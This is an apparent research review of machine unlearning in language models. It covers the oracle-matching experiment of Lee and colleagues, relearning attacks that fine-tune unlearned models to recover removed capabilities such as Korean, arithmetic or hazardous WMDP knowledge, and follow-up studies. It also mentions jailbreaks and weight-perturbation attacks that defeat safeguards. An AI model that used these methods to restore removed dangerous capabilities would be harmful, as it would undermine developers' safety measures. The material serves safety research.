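# Matching an oracle's outputs does not protect a model against relearning unlearned capabilities

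## Unlearning, oracles and relearning attacks

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it loses a chosen capability or piece of knowledge but keeps the rest. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took a language model with an unwanted capability and trained it to match the outputs of an "oracle", a model that had never seen the data behind that capability, until the two behaved almost identically. They then trained both models on that data, and the first model regained the capability much faster than the oracle acquired it. A third model, which had started from random weights and learned from the same oracle outputs, acquired the capability about as slowly as the oracle.

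### Why remove a capability

Language models learn their abilities from very large collections of text, and nobody selects those abilities one at a time, so some are unwelcome. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) roughly measures how much a model knows that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system, using 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves the knowledge in place, and users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Developers could instead remove dangerous text before training, but Lee and colleagues consider precise filtering impractical at the scale of modern training sets.

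A third approach, unlearning, is to remove the capability from the finished model so that a jailbreak cannot elicit it. This matters most for models whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download, since anyone can then train them further. Unlearning is not very precise. Li and colleagues' method roughly preserved scores on college biology but greatly lowered scores on introductory virology and computer security, subjects that many people need for good reasons. They did not apply it to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

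Much of the research on unlearning grew out of privacy law, in particular the "right to be forgotten", under which a person can ask a company to erase their data. This research aims for a model that matches one retrained without that data. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. A model is trained on all of them and then made to forget some, and a statistical test compares it with a model that never saw the forgotten ones. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the general definition, under which unlearning succeeds if the models it produces are within a set tolerance, by some chosen measure of distance, of the models that retraining without the data would produce. Yoon, Jun and No would like to reserve the word "unlearning" for this aim alone.

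The capability aim is to make a skill hard to recover, whichever documents it came from. This can conflict with the privacy aim. Suppose a company must delete a set of mathematical solutions that it used without permission. If a model retrained without them would still be good at mathematics, then an unlearned model that stays good at mathematics meets the privacy aim, but it would fail if the aim were to remove mathematical skill. Yoon and colleagues also allow the distance between the unlearned and retrained models to be measured by their behavior. Under that definition, a model passes when its outputs match those of the retrained model, regardless of how its weights would respond to further training. That is not enough to keep a dangerous skill out of reach, because further training could restore it.

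### The Korean example

Lee and colleagues used the example of a model trained on equal amounts of English and Korean text. Its developers want it to lose its Korean but still predict English. We can define all the terms needed here with this example.

The *retain set* is a collection of English documents, which show what the model should keep. The *forget set* is a collection of Korean documents. The *reference model* is trained on both languages. The *oracle* has the same design but is trained only on English, so it never learned Korean. Other papers call it the retain model or the retrained model.

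Nobody has an oracle for a real large language model. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) explain that retraining costs too much for most people and that it is very hard to find every passage in a huge training set that bears on the target. It is also hard to guess how the oracle would behave. When they asked a stand-in oracle about invented authors it had never read about, it made up plausible answers instead of declining to answer, and a GPT-4o judge classed its answers to 74 percent of the questions as hallucinations. Experiments that need a true oracle therefore use small models or invented facts, where the experimenters control all the relevant data.

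A *relearning attack* fine-tunes (further trains) an unlearned model on forget data, here Korean text, to measure how quickly its Korean returns. The attacker can choose the learning rate, which sets the size of the step at each update, so Lee and colleagues run the attack at several rates and count only the most successful run.

Relearning Korean is weak evidence that an unlearned model retained knowledge of it, because any model, including the oracle, will learn Korean from enough text. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, saw this as the main weakness of earlier relearning tests. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether the model recovered old knowledge during training or learned it anew. An oracle provides that baseline. If the unlearned model regains Korean no faster than the oracle learns it, the unlearning has achieved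 *removal*. If it regains Korean faster, the unlearning was only *suppression*, meaning that the model stopped showing its Korean but could still learn it more easily than a model that never knew any.

### Next-token probabilities and distillation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ordinary training uses only the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text, so a lower loss means better prediction. The reference model of Lee and colleagues had a loss of 3.47 on Korean text, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 32.

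*Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the probabilities of another, the teacher. At each position the student has to reproduce the teacher's whole list of probabilities, including those for tokens that did not come next. The usual measure of its error is the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, summed over the vocabulary:

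KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) · ln[ p(i) / q(i) ]

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the text so far is "The cat sat on the". The teacher gives "mat" 0.7, "floor" 0.2 and "roof" 0.1. The student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then

KL = 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.236 − 0.081 − 0.069 ≈ 0.085

The divergence is zero only when the two lists are the same. It is called "forward" because it weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it rises sharply when the student gives too little probability to a token that the teacher gives some. A student with probabilities of 0.7, 0.29 and 0.01 matches the teacher exactly on "mat" but gives "roof" only a tenth of the teacher's probability. Its divergence is 0.156, nearly twice that of the student that was moderately wrong about all three tokens.

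*Oracle matching* is distillation with the oracle as teacher. If the divergence between the student and the oracle reached zero at every position in both Korean and English text, nobody could distinguish the two models using only their outputs on those texts.

### How the common methods work

Without an oracle to copy, unlearning methods have to aim at something else.

**GradDiff** (gradient difference), one of the baselines that Maini and colleagues tested, minimizes the retain loss minus the forget loss. Each update therefore makes the model better at English and worse at Korean. The second term has no lower bound, so training can keep reducing the probability of the correct Korean token indefinitely. Halving that probability improves the objective by the same amount whether it starts at one in ten or one in a billion. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the Korean loss rose from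 3.47 to 35.1 at the highest learning rate they tried, while the English loss rose only from 4.94 to 5.08. Lowering the correct token's probability also doesn't by itself make the model uncertain, because, as *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) points out, the lost probability may move to another specific token, such as a close synonym.

**MaxEnt** (maximum entropy) addresses that by setting a fixed target. On forget data, it minimizes the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and a uniform distribution, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, and it adds an ordinary loss on the retain data. In the cat example, the target would be one third for each token. Yuan and colleagues chose a uniform target because a randomly initialized model, which has not learned from any data, makes predictions that are close to uniform. In the experiments of Lee and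 colleagues, MaxEnt raised the Korean loss to 12.38 at the highest learning rate. Their models use the Gemma 2 tokenizer, and a uniform guess over its roughly 256,000 tokens has a loss of about 12.45, so MaxEnt nearly reached its target.

**RMU** (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces as it processes text. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, RMU picks one random direction in the space of activations, scales it by a constant, and trains the model until its activations on forget text match the result. Another loss term keeps the activations on retain text close to their original values. Li and colleagues describe a similar method, CUT, which replaces the random direction with the difference between the model's activations on a prompt calling it a novice in a subject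 and on a prompt calling it an expert.

**NPO** (negative preference optimization) is a restrained form of gradient ascent, the half of GradDiff that raises the forget loss. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent on its own soon wrecks a model, which ends up producing gibberish. For each forget example they take the ratio r of the probability that the current model gives the text to the probability that the original model gave it, and minimize

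(2/β) · ln(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (r^β + 1). At the start r is 1 and so is the multiplier. With β set to 1, the multiplier has dropped to 0.18 by the time the probability is a tenth of what it was, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth, so the pressure fades on examples that the model has already lost. In a simple logistic-regression setting Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent drifts away from the starting weights in proportion to the number of steps, and NPO only in proportion to its logarithm.

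None of these formulas includes the oracle. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained only on English to make uniform predictions on Korean text, or to move its activations in an arbitrary direction. Zhang and colleagues note that gradient ascent may at first bring a model closer to the retrained model, then move it far past that point.

### What fine-tuning had shown by 2024

Unlearning looked effective in early tests. When Li and colleagues applied CUT to Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, its accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, where guessing gives 25. Its accuracy on the MMLU exam questions, which measure general knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer off a model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance,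 which Li and colleagues took as evidence that CUT did more than mask the knowledge. On a larger model, an automated search for jailbreaks that had broken the original in under 50 steps still got gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500, though that trial covered just two prompts.

All of these tests leave the weights unchanged. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model, but designed their test so that the attacker could not reteach the answers being tested. They used facts chosen so that knowing some would not help in guessing the others, such as the years of various twentieth-century events, and unlearned all of them. Then they fine-tuned the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. If an unlearned model answers those correctly, it must be using information that remained in its weights after unlearning.

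The experiments, mainly on Llama 3 8B, tested GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers. For facts learned during the original training, fine-tuning brought the unlearned models to at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. The attack used only 628 questions and at most six passes over them. Stronger unlearning did not help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to ruin the model's general performance, fine-tuning still recovered the unlearned facts about years.

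Two of their controls support this finding. In the first, they took a model that had never seen a set of randomly generated birthdays and fine-tuned it on most of them. Its accuracy on the rest never exceeded 31.2 percent, so fine-tuning on some birthdays was not teaching the model the others. In the second, they ensured that the facts were still present after unlearning. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays dropped to 35 percent, but fine-tuning on some of them quickly brought it back to 83 percent.

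GradDiff and training on wrong answers held up much better when a model had learned the birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning instead of in its original training, with less than 35 percent recovered. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is shallow and easier to reverse. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model about invented authors through fine-tuning, may therefore overstate how well unlearning methods work.

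Others had found similar weaknesses. Deeb and Roger cite Lynch and colleagues, who extracted supposedly unlearned Harry Potter knowledge from a model in several ways, including by changing the format of the questions, and small-scale relearning attacks by Hu and colleagues and by Łucki and colleagues. But the evidence was better for facts than for skills. Deeb and Roger's design needs items where learning one does not help with the others, and they say it cannot handle a capability such as coding. Korean has the same problem, since reading some of it helps with the rest, so for a skill the model has to be compared with an oracle.

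Two explanations remained for these failures. The methods may have imitated the oracle badly because they targeted uniform guesses or random activations instead of the outputs of a model trained without the data. In that case, better imitation would give better protection. Or the methods may have failed because they started with a model that had already learned Korean and corrected only its outputs, in which case even perfect imitation might fail.

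## The oracle-matching experiment

Lee and colleagues tested whether imitating an oracle more closely protects a model better against relearning. They built a true oracle, trained a reference model to copy its outputs almost perfectly, and then attacked both.

The work came out of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Alex Cloud, who led the team with Alexander Turner, suggested studying oracle matching. Alex Infanger built a pilot version, and Bruce Lee ran most of the experiments in the paper. Lee and colleagues posted a summary on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, on June 13, 2025. The paper appeared later that year at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

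### The models and their data

For the language version of the experiment, Lee and colleagues shrank the design of Gemma 2, Google's family of open models, to about 100 million parameters. They trained the reference model on a billion tokens of English web pages and a billion tokens of Korean ones, and the oracle on the English pages alone. To measure how well each model predicted a language, they computed its loss on 500,000 tokens held back from training.

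These models are weak. The reference model's loss of 4.94 on English corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 140. Google trained Gemma-2-2B, a full-sized member of the family, on two trillion tokens, a thousand times as many as the small model saw. The small model also uses most of its parameters to represent its vocabulary. It has about 256,000 tokens with 320 numbers for each, or about 82 million parameters, which leaves few for the layers that turn those tokens into predictions. In a large model the layers hold most of the parameters, and a capability might be spread over the weights quite differently.

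The arithmetic models are larger, at about 300 million parameters, but had even less training, with 1,000 steps on about 100 million tokens, or one token for every three parameters. The aim is to keep addition and subtraction and remove multiplication and division. Lee and colleagues used a program to generate a million problems, some as equations and some as word problems, and mixed them with English text. A quarter of the reference model's mixture was arithmetic, covering all four operations. For the oracle, they replaced the multiplication and division with more English, which left one eighth of the mixture as arithmetic. Both models therefore got the same amount of addition and subtraction and the same amount of training overall.

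The arithmetic reference model got about 87 percent of both kinds of problem right. The multiplication problems use only the numbers from 1 to 20, so there are 400 different ones, and the half million test questions on multiplication and division inevitably repeat facts from the half million training questions. The model's score therefore doesn't show that it learned to multiply in general, and the capability to be removed is closer to knowing a times table than to a general skill.

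Korean, by contrast, is a very broad subject, and it made up half of the reference model's training text. Neither version of the experiment closely resembles the removal of a narrow subject, such as ways to make a virus spread more easily, which a developer is more likely to want. Such a subject takes up a tiny part of the training data and shares most of its vocabulary and background knowledge with subjects worth keeping.

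### Copying the oracle

Oracle matching used the forward KL divergence as its loss, which trains the student to reproduce the oracle's predictions. For example, ordinary training on the Korean sentence "Hanguk-ui sudo-neun Seoul-ida" ("The capital of Korea is Seoul") raises the probability of "Seoul" after the preceding words. Oracle matching instead trains the student to match the oracle's prediction at that point. The oracle never trained on Korean, so it probably doesn't give "Seoul" a high probability.

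Lee and colleagues did this over the whole training mixture, including the forget data. The language student trained for one pass over all two billion tokens, with the same peak learning rate as in pretraining. The arithmetic student trained for 1,000 steps, the same number as in pretraining, but at a somewhat higher learning rate.

Oracle matching used far more training than unlearning normally does. When the same team applied GradDiff and MaxEnt to the language model, they made 100 updates on batches of four passages. Oracle matching took about 1,500 updates on batches of 640, going by the settings they list. A short unlearning run might fail because it hardly changes the weights, but here the student had about as much training to replace its Korean predictions as the reference model had to learn them. The long training was meant to give imitation the best possible chance of working. Nobody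 would do this in practice, since a developer who already had an oracle could release it.

They called the result Student (Reference). They also trained Student (Random) with the same teacher, text and settings, but started it from random weights. Any difference between the two students should therefore come from their starting weights.

Student (Random) processes a billion tokens of Korean text during matching, whereas the oracle's training contained none. But the student is trained only to copy the outputs of the oracle, which can't predict Korean, and is not rewarded for predicting Korean correctly.

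| Model | Starting weights | Language training | Arithmetic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Random | 1 billion tokens of English | 1,000 steps on addition, subtraction and English |
| Reference model | Random | 2 billion tokens of English and Korean | 1,000 steps on all four operations and English |
| Student (Reference) | Reference model | 2 billion more tokens, copying the oracle | 1,000 more steps, copying the oracle |
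| Student (Random) | Random | 2 billion tokens, copying the oracle | 1,000 steps, copying the oracle |

### The relearning attack

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the oracle and both students on forget data for 500 steps. The language version used about eight million tokens of Korean, under 1 percent of the Korean in the reference model's pretraining. The arithmetic version used about two million tokens, with one part multiplication and division to three parts English.

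The researchers repeated every attack at ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, and tested the model every five steps. The highest rate is two and a half times the peak rate used in pretraining. At each test they recorded the best score that any of the ten rates had produced by then, so the worst-case curve can combine scores from different runs. A very low rate barely changes the weights in 500 steps, and a very high one can damage the model, so a model attacked at only one rate might look resistant just because that rate was unsuitable.

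All these attacks work by fine-tuning on forget data. One successful attack is enough to show that Student (Reference) is vulnerable, but the results are weaker evidence that Student (Random) is safe, because a different kind of attack might reveal a difference between it and the oracle. In a later experiment on the WMDP questions, the team found that the RepNoise defense held up better against some attacks but was much more vulnerable when the attacker slightly shrank and perturbed the weights before fine-tuning. They did not report trying this on the oracle-matched students.

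### How fast each model relearned

During matching, the KL divergence from the oracle fell toward zero for both students. Lee calls them behaviorally equivalent to the oracle in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account he wrote shortly before the conference. The equivalence is very close but not exact, and it covers the kinds of text used for matching. The paper plots the divergence but gives no final value.

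Under the attack, Student (Reference) quickly regained both Korean and multiplication and division, while the oracle and Student (Random) learned them slowly and, by Lee's account, at roughly the same rate. Student (Reference) was faster at all ten learning rates and in the comparison of best scores, so the gap did not depend on finding a clever attack. Bad imitation therefore can't be the only reason unlearned models relearn quickly.

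Student (Random) was also an imperfect copy of its oracle, and its matching used just as much Korean text, yet it relearned about as slowly as a model trained on no Korean. This makes it hard to explain the result by supposing that copying an oracle always leaves a model easier to retrain than the oracle itself, whether because the copy is imperfect or because the matching used Korean text.

Lee and colleagues report these results as curves too, without a table, so they give no exact figure for how many times faster Student (Reference) relearned. They don't mention repeating this experiment with different random seeds, though they used five seeds for a later one. The gap appears in two very different tasks, at two model sizes, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run. The claim that Student (Random) and the oracle relearn at the same speed is less certain, because small differences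 between them could easily be noise.

By the end of the attack, even the arithmetic oracle, which had never trained on multiplication or division, got about half of those problems right. The reference model had reached 87 percent after its full pretraining, so 500 small steps took the oracle more than halfway to that accuracy. An attacker with more data or more training steps could presumably raise it further. At best, a defense against this attack can force the attacker to teach the capability from scratch, which isn't very hard for a small times table.

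Lee and colleagues described the result more boldly in the NeurIPS abstract than in the original one. They first wrote that it suggested that fine-tuning on outputs is not enough for robust unlearning, and later that training can drastically change a model's behavior "while leaving its underlying capabilities intact". The original wording is closer to what they measured, because relearning speed alone can't show whether a capability is intact. A model that relearns Korean quickly might have kept all of its Korean, only lightly suppressed, or it might have lost a good deal and kept enough to give it a head start.

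### The effect of extra training

The head start may also come from Student (Reference) having trained more than the other models before the attack, a possibility Lee and colleagues do not discuss. In the language version, it had trained on four billion tokens, two in pretraining and two in matching, against two billion for Student (Random) and one billion for the oracle. In the arithmetic version, it had trained for 2,000 steps, against 1,000 for each of the others. So Student (Reference) differs from the other models both in having once learned the forget data and in having had more training.

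The second difference alone could make a model learn Korean faster than the oracle, even if the model had never seen Korean before. A model that has trained for longer, and on more varied text, may have developed general mechanisms for picking up patterns, such as tracking which words tend to occur together, that would help it learn any new language.

To test this, researchers could pretrain another model on the same billion tokens of English plus a billion tokens of something unrelated to Korean, such as Finnish, then match it to the same oracle and attack it in the same way. If it learned Korean as slowly as the oracle, Student (Reference)'s head start would have to come from the Korean in its pretraining. If it learned Korean as fast as Student (Reference), most of the head start would come from the extra training. A result in between would show how much each contributed.

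The existing models offer some evidence that extra training is not the main cause. Student (Random) trained on twice as many tokens as the language oracle but had no obvious advantage in relearning Korean. However, the student spent all of that training copying a model that had seen only English, so it may have learned little that the oracle hadn't, whereas a billion tokens of Finnish would have taught it a second language.

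Deeb and Roger's earlier experiments avoid this problem for isolated facts, because a model that is generally good at learning still can't work out a birthday that never appears in the fine-tuning data. It would be surprising if languages worked completely differently, but no one has yet measured how much of the gap in the Korean experiment comes from stored knowledge of Korean.

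## Why models with the same outputs relearn at different speeds

A model's outputs depend on how its weights combine, so many different sets of weights can produce the same outputs. But the effect of a training step depends on the individual weights, so two models can give the same outputs on every text and still learn different amounts from the same Korean sentence.

### A model with two weights

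A toy model with two weights, a and b, invented for illustration, can produce this effect. Its output for an input x is a·b·x, so if x is always 1, the output is a·b. Suppose the reference model has a = 1.5 and b = 2.5, so it outputs 3.75, and the oracle outputs 0.

To imitate the oracle, the reference model has to minimize ½(ab)², half its squared error. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with extremely small steps, the weights change at the rates

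da/dt = −ab · b

db/dt = −ab · a

Each weight shrinks in proportion to the size of the other, so the smaller weight, a, shrinks faster. The squares a² and b² fall at the same rate, 2a²b², so the difference b² − a² stays constant. It starts at 6.25 − 2.25 = 4 and is still 4 when the output reaches 0, which leaves a = 0 and b = 2. Both rates are then zero, so b stays at 2 however long the matching continues.

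A freshly initialized model might have a = 0 and b = 0.1. It also outputs 0, so training it to match the oracle's outputs leaves it unchanged.

Suppose an attacker trains both models towards an output of 1, with the loss ½(ab − 1)² and a step size of 0.1. Since a is 0, the first step changes only a, which rises by 0.1 · b. In the matched reference model, a becomes 0.2 and the output 0.2 · 2 = 0.4. In the fresh model, a becomes 0.01 and the output 0.01 · 0.1 = 0.001. The output after this step is 0.1 · b², because b determines how much a rises and then multiplies a, so a value of b that is 20 times larger gives an output that is 400 times larger. If the attack continues, the matched model's output passes 0.5 on the second step and the fresh model's on the 31st.

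Suppression is the usual outcome in this toy model, but not a necessary one. If the reference model had started with a = b, the difference b² − a² would have been 0 and both weights would have shrunk towards 0, leaving a model that relearns even more slowly than the fresh one. This requires the two weights to start equal, or nearly so.

### After one training step

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove a more general result in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* They divide a model into a representation and a prediction head. The representation φ(x) is the list of numbers that the last hidden layer produces for an input x. The prediction head is the final set of weights, which turns that list into outputs. In the toy model, b is the representation and a is the head.

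Suppose an unlearned model and a retrained one (an oracle) give identical outputs on N inputs. Take one gradient step on the head of each, using only input xᵢ and its label. The output for another input xⱼ then changes by

−η · gᵢ · (φ(xᵢ) · φ(xⱼ))

where η is the step size and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. Both models have the same gᵢ, because they have the same outputs and the same label. Only the last factor can differ. It is the dot product of the two representations, which is large when the model represents the two inputs strongly and in similar ways.

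Their Proposition 3.1 adds up the squared differences over all pairs of inputs:

Σᵢ ‖F⁺retr,i − F⁺unl,i‖² / (η²‖gᵢ‖²) = ‖Φretr Φretrᵀ − Φunl Φunlᵀ‖²

Here F⁺ holds a model's outputs on all N inputs after the step on input i. Φ holds the representations, one per row, so ΦΦᵀ is the table of their dot products. If the two models' tables differ in any entry, some single step will make their outputs differ.

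The toy model satisfies this equation. It has one input, and g is −1 for both models, so the left side is (0.4 − 0.001)² / 0.1² ≈ 15.92. The right side is (2² − 0.1²)² = 3.99² ≈ 15.92.

This suggests how Student (Reference) could relearn Korean quickly. If it still represents related Korean sentences in similar ways, a training step on one also improves its predictions on many others. Nothing in the oracle's training rewarded grouping Korean sentences by meaning or grammar, so it would have to learn those groupings during the attack.

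The proposition covers a single step on the head alone, whereas Lee and colleagues' attack updated the whole model for 500 steps. It also gives the size of the gap between the two models but not which one learns faster. Some internal differences create no gap. If one model's representations are a rotated copy of the other's, every dot product is the same, and the two models respond identically.

### Small leftover differences

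Lee and colleagues matched Student (Reference) to the oracle closely but not exactly. Perhaps the student gave the right Korean tokens slightly more probability than the oracle did, and fine-tuning amplified that difference.

The proposition shows that relearning speeds can differ without any such leftover, since it assumes that the outputs are exactly equal. In the toy model, a leftover also makes very little difference. Suppose the matching stops slightly early, leaving the reference model's output at 0.001 instead of 0. The first step of the attack then raises that output to 0.4006 instead of 0.4. If the fresh model starts with the same leftover, at a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the leftover puts it one step ahead, out of the 31 steps it takes to pass 0.5.

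Student (Random) is also an imperfect copy, but it relearns slowly, which is further evidence against the objection. This doesn't show that leftover differences contributed nothing, however. The average divergence could be close to zero even if there were larger differences on a few rare tokens, and these differences might be larger in one student than in the other. Researchers could check by continuing the matching for much longer. If Student (Reference)'s advantage came from leftover differences, the advantage should shrink as those differences shrink.

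### Image classifiers

Dolgova and colleagues also experimented on small image classifiers. They applied eight unlearning methods to remove 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs, and retrained models without those classes for comparison. To compare the models' internals, they looked for patterns of response across images that recur in separately trained models. They then measured which of the retrained models' patterns the unlearned models lacked, and which extra patterns the unlearned models had.

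Next they froze each model's representation, replaced its prediction head and trained the new head on the retain images and half of the forget images. The more an unlearned model's patterns differed from the retrained models' patterns, the more its accuracy on the removed classes differed from theirs. This accuracy was higher than the retrained models' for some methods and lower for others.

Internal differences can also make a model worse at learning. When Dolgova and colleagues trained new heads to recognize 102 kinds of flower, the retrained models reached 90.3 percent accuracy. Models unlearned by training on random labels reached 75.5 percent, and they lacked more of the features that the retrained models used on those images than any other models tested.

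These are correlations, so Dolgova and colleagues also edited the representations directly. For models unlearned with a method called SalUn, adding the missing patterns recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers, while adding random patterns did not. Removing the extra patterns as well brought relearning much closer to that of the retrained models. A control that removed the same extra patterns but added random ones also brought relearning closer, though by less. This is fairly good evidence that the internal differences cause the differences in behavior. However, the unlearned models resembled the retrained ones only on standard measures such as accuracy, and did not match their full outputs.

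Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) measured relearning speed directly in another study of image classifiers, *Erased, but Not Gone*. They removed one of the ten classes from models trained on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned the models on five images of that class. Seven of ten retrained models reached 90 percent accuracy on the class, after 44 to 48 passes over the images. Models unlearned with a method called SSD needed 25 to 35 passes, and two of the three unlearned with POUR-D needed 15 or 16. Models unlearned with a third method, Amnesiac, never reached 90 percent in three runs, even though their representation of the removed class differed much more from the retrained models' than SSD's or POUR-D's did. A model can evidently differ a great deal from the oracle internally and still resist relearning.

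### Language models with known contents

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an exact replication of the oracle-matching experiment. In the closest test on language models, Kaleem (2026, *Compared to What?*) built models that had stopped giving certain facts but definitely still contained them.

Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a birth city from a list of 12. Two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, learned the cities of 108 of these people, and Kaleem then tried to make the models forget the cities of 48 of them. The oracles started from the same base models and trained on everything except those 48 people. For the deliberately suppressed models, Kaleem froze the lower layers and applied NPO only to the upper ones. The frozen layers process prompts exactly as they did before unlearning, so they retain whatever they encoded about the 48 people.

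Kaleem compared models at the point where each gave the right city for at most 15 percent of the forgotten people while keeping most of its other abilities. The comparison uses AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten person's score from the unlearned model is higher than a randomly chosen forgotten person's score from the oracle, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the scores don't distinguish the two models, and 1 means the unlearned model always scores higher.

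Accuracy on questions about the birth cities, including reworded ones, barely distinguished the suppressed models from the oracle, which had never learned the facts (AUROC 0.51 to 0.58). Kaleem then fine-tuned the models on half of the forgotten people and measured how much they improved on the other half, compared with fine-tuning on people that no model had been taught about. This relearning gain distinguished the suppressed models from the oracle better, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.80. Linear probes also distinguished them.

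The two measurements disagreed when Kaleem applied them to ordinary NPO and RMU, which can change the lower layers too:

| AUROC against the oracle | Lower layers frozen | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.52 to 0.62 | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.69 | 0.82 |

Both methods appeared to have removed the facts when tested with probes, but not when tested by relearning. The result for RMU is clear, although it comes from one run on one model. The result for NPO is weaker than Kaleem suggests, because its lowest values are about the same as the 0.58 that Kaleem treats as no real difference for reworded questions. Kaleem also tested relearning on only one oracle, so there is no measure of how much two oracles would differ by chance.

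None of these unlearned models fully matched the oracle's outputs. An oracle that was never trained on a person should not assign an especially low probability to that person's true birth city, but the unlearned models did. RMU made the correct city about 2,400 times less probable than the oracle did, and NPO made it at least billions of times less probable. Some of this was general damage, since NPO also greatly lowered the probabilities for people that no model had been taught about, but the drop was larger for the forgotten people.

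Kaleem's study therefore matches accuracy, not the whole output distribution. It supports the 2025 result but does not replicate it. It also counts against one version of the objection that leftover differences in outputs explain the faster relearning, because these models relearned faster than the oracle even though they started with less probability on the right answer.

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap on TOFU's invented authors. They attacked a one-billion-parameter Llama model by fine-tuning it on retain data, forget data or both, and scored how much of the forgotten answers it could reproduce, from 0 to 1. On average, the attacks raised the score by 0.008 for a model that had never seen those authors, by 0.12 for one unlearned with NPO, by about 0.2 for gradient ascent or GradDiff, and by 0.42 for RMU. The unlearned models did not match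 an oracle's outputs either.

### Agreement on some wordings only

Two models can also seem to have the same outputs if they are tested on too few inputs. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught made-up facts to nine small language models, tried many ways of removing them, and compared the results with models retrained without those facts. Some unlearned models were close to the retrained one on the wordings used in training, but they still retained the facts. On new wordings, their loss was on average 2.82 lower than that of a model that had never learned the facts, which corresponds to giving the right answer about 17 times the probability.

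Kaleem cites this figure as an independent finding of the same gap, but Yang and Yeung's models gave the forgotten answers too much probability, while Kaleem's gave them too little. Both studies also found that gradient ascent and NPO pushed the loss on forgotten facts far above the retrained model's.

Student (Reference) seems unlikely to have had the same problem of matching the oracle on its training text while still predicting other Korean well. It was trained to match the oracle on a billion tokens of varied Korean web pages, whereas Yang and Yeung's models had seen a handful of sentence patterns. It is still worth checking the divergence on very different kinds of Korean, such as poetry or chat messages.

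Yang and Yeung also built a model that kept all its knowledge. They left its weights unchanged and subtracted 10 from the scores of the answers it was supposed to forget, just before the model turned its scores into probabilities. In 12 of 45 trials, this crude change was enough to pass all their output-based tests. They note that such a model would relearn the facts instantly.

### How far the weights move

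*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the distance between an unlearned model's weights and the original's predicts how well the model resists relearning. The researchers made image classifiers forget some unusual pictures of airplanes, and accuracy on those pictures fell to about 50 percent, the same as for a model retrained without them. Fine-tuning on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten pictures, then brought accuracy on them back to nearly 100 percent, while the retrained model stayed at 50 percent. Unlearning methods that had moved the weights further from the original resisted better, and the researchers designed new methods that do this deliberately.

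In the toy model, distance from the starting point slows relearning only if it comes from changing the right weights. The matched reference model lies 1.58 from its starting point, and the slow-learning fresh model lies 2.83 from it. But a model with a = 0 and b = −2 lies 4.74 away and relearns exactly as fast as the matched one, because only the size of b affects relearning speed.

Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 30 unlearned language models. The rank correlation between how far a model's weights moved and how much it relearned was only −0.36, where −1 would mean that models that moved further always relearned less. The correlation was −0.78 when they instead measured whether the changes fell on weights that matter more for forget data than for retain data. Some of the 30 models came from a pruning method they had designed around the same idea. Without those models,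 the correlations were −0.10 and −0.74.

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) scores how accessible the forgotten facts remain inside a model before any attack. The score correlated weakly with later recovery, with a rank correlation of 0.35. The correlation was still 0.33 after controlling for how well the model seemed to have forgotten and for its general usefulness, so these behavioral measures explain hardly any of the relationship.

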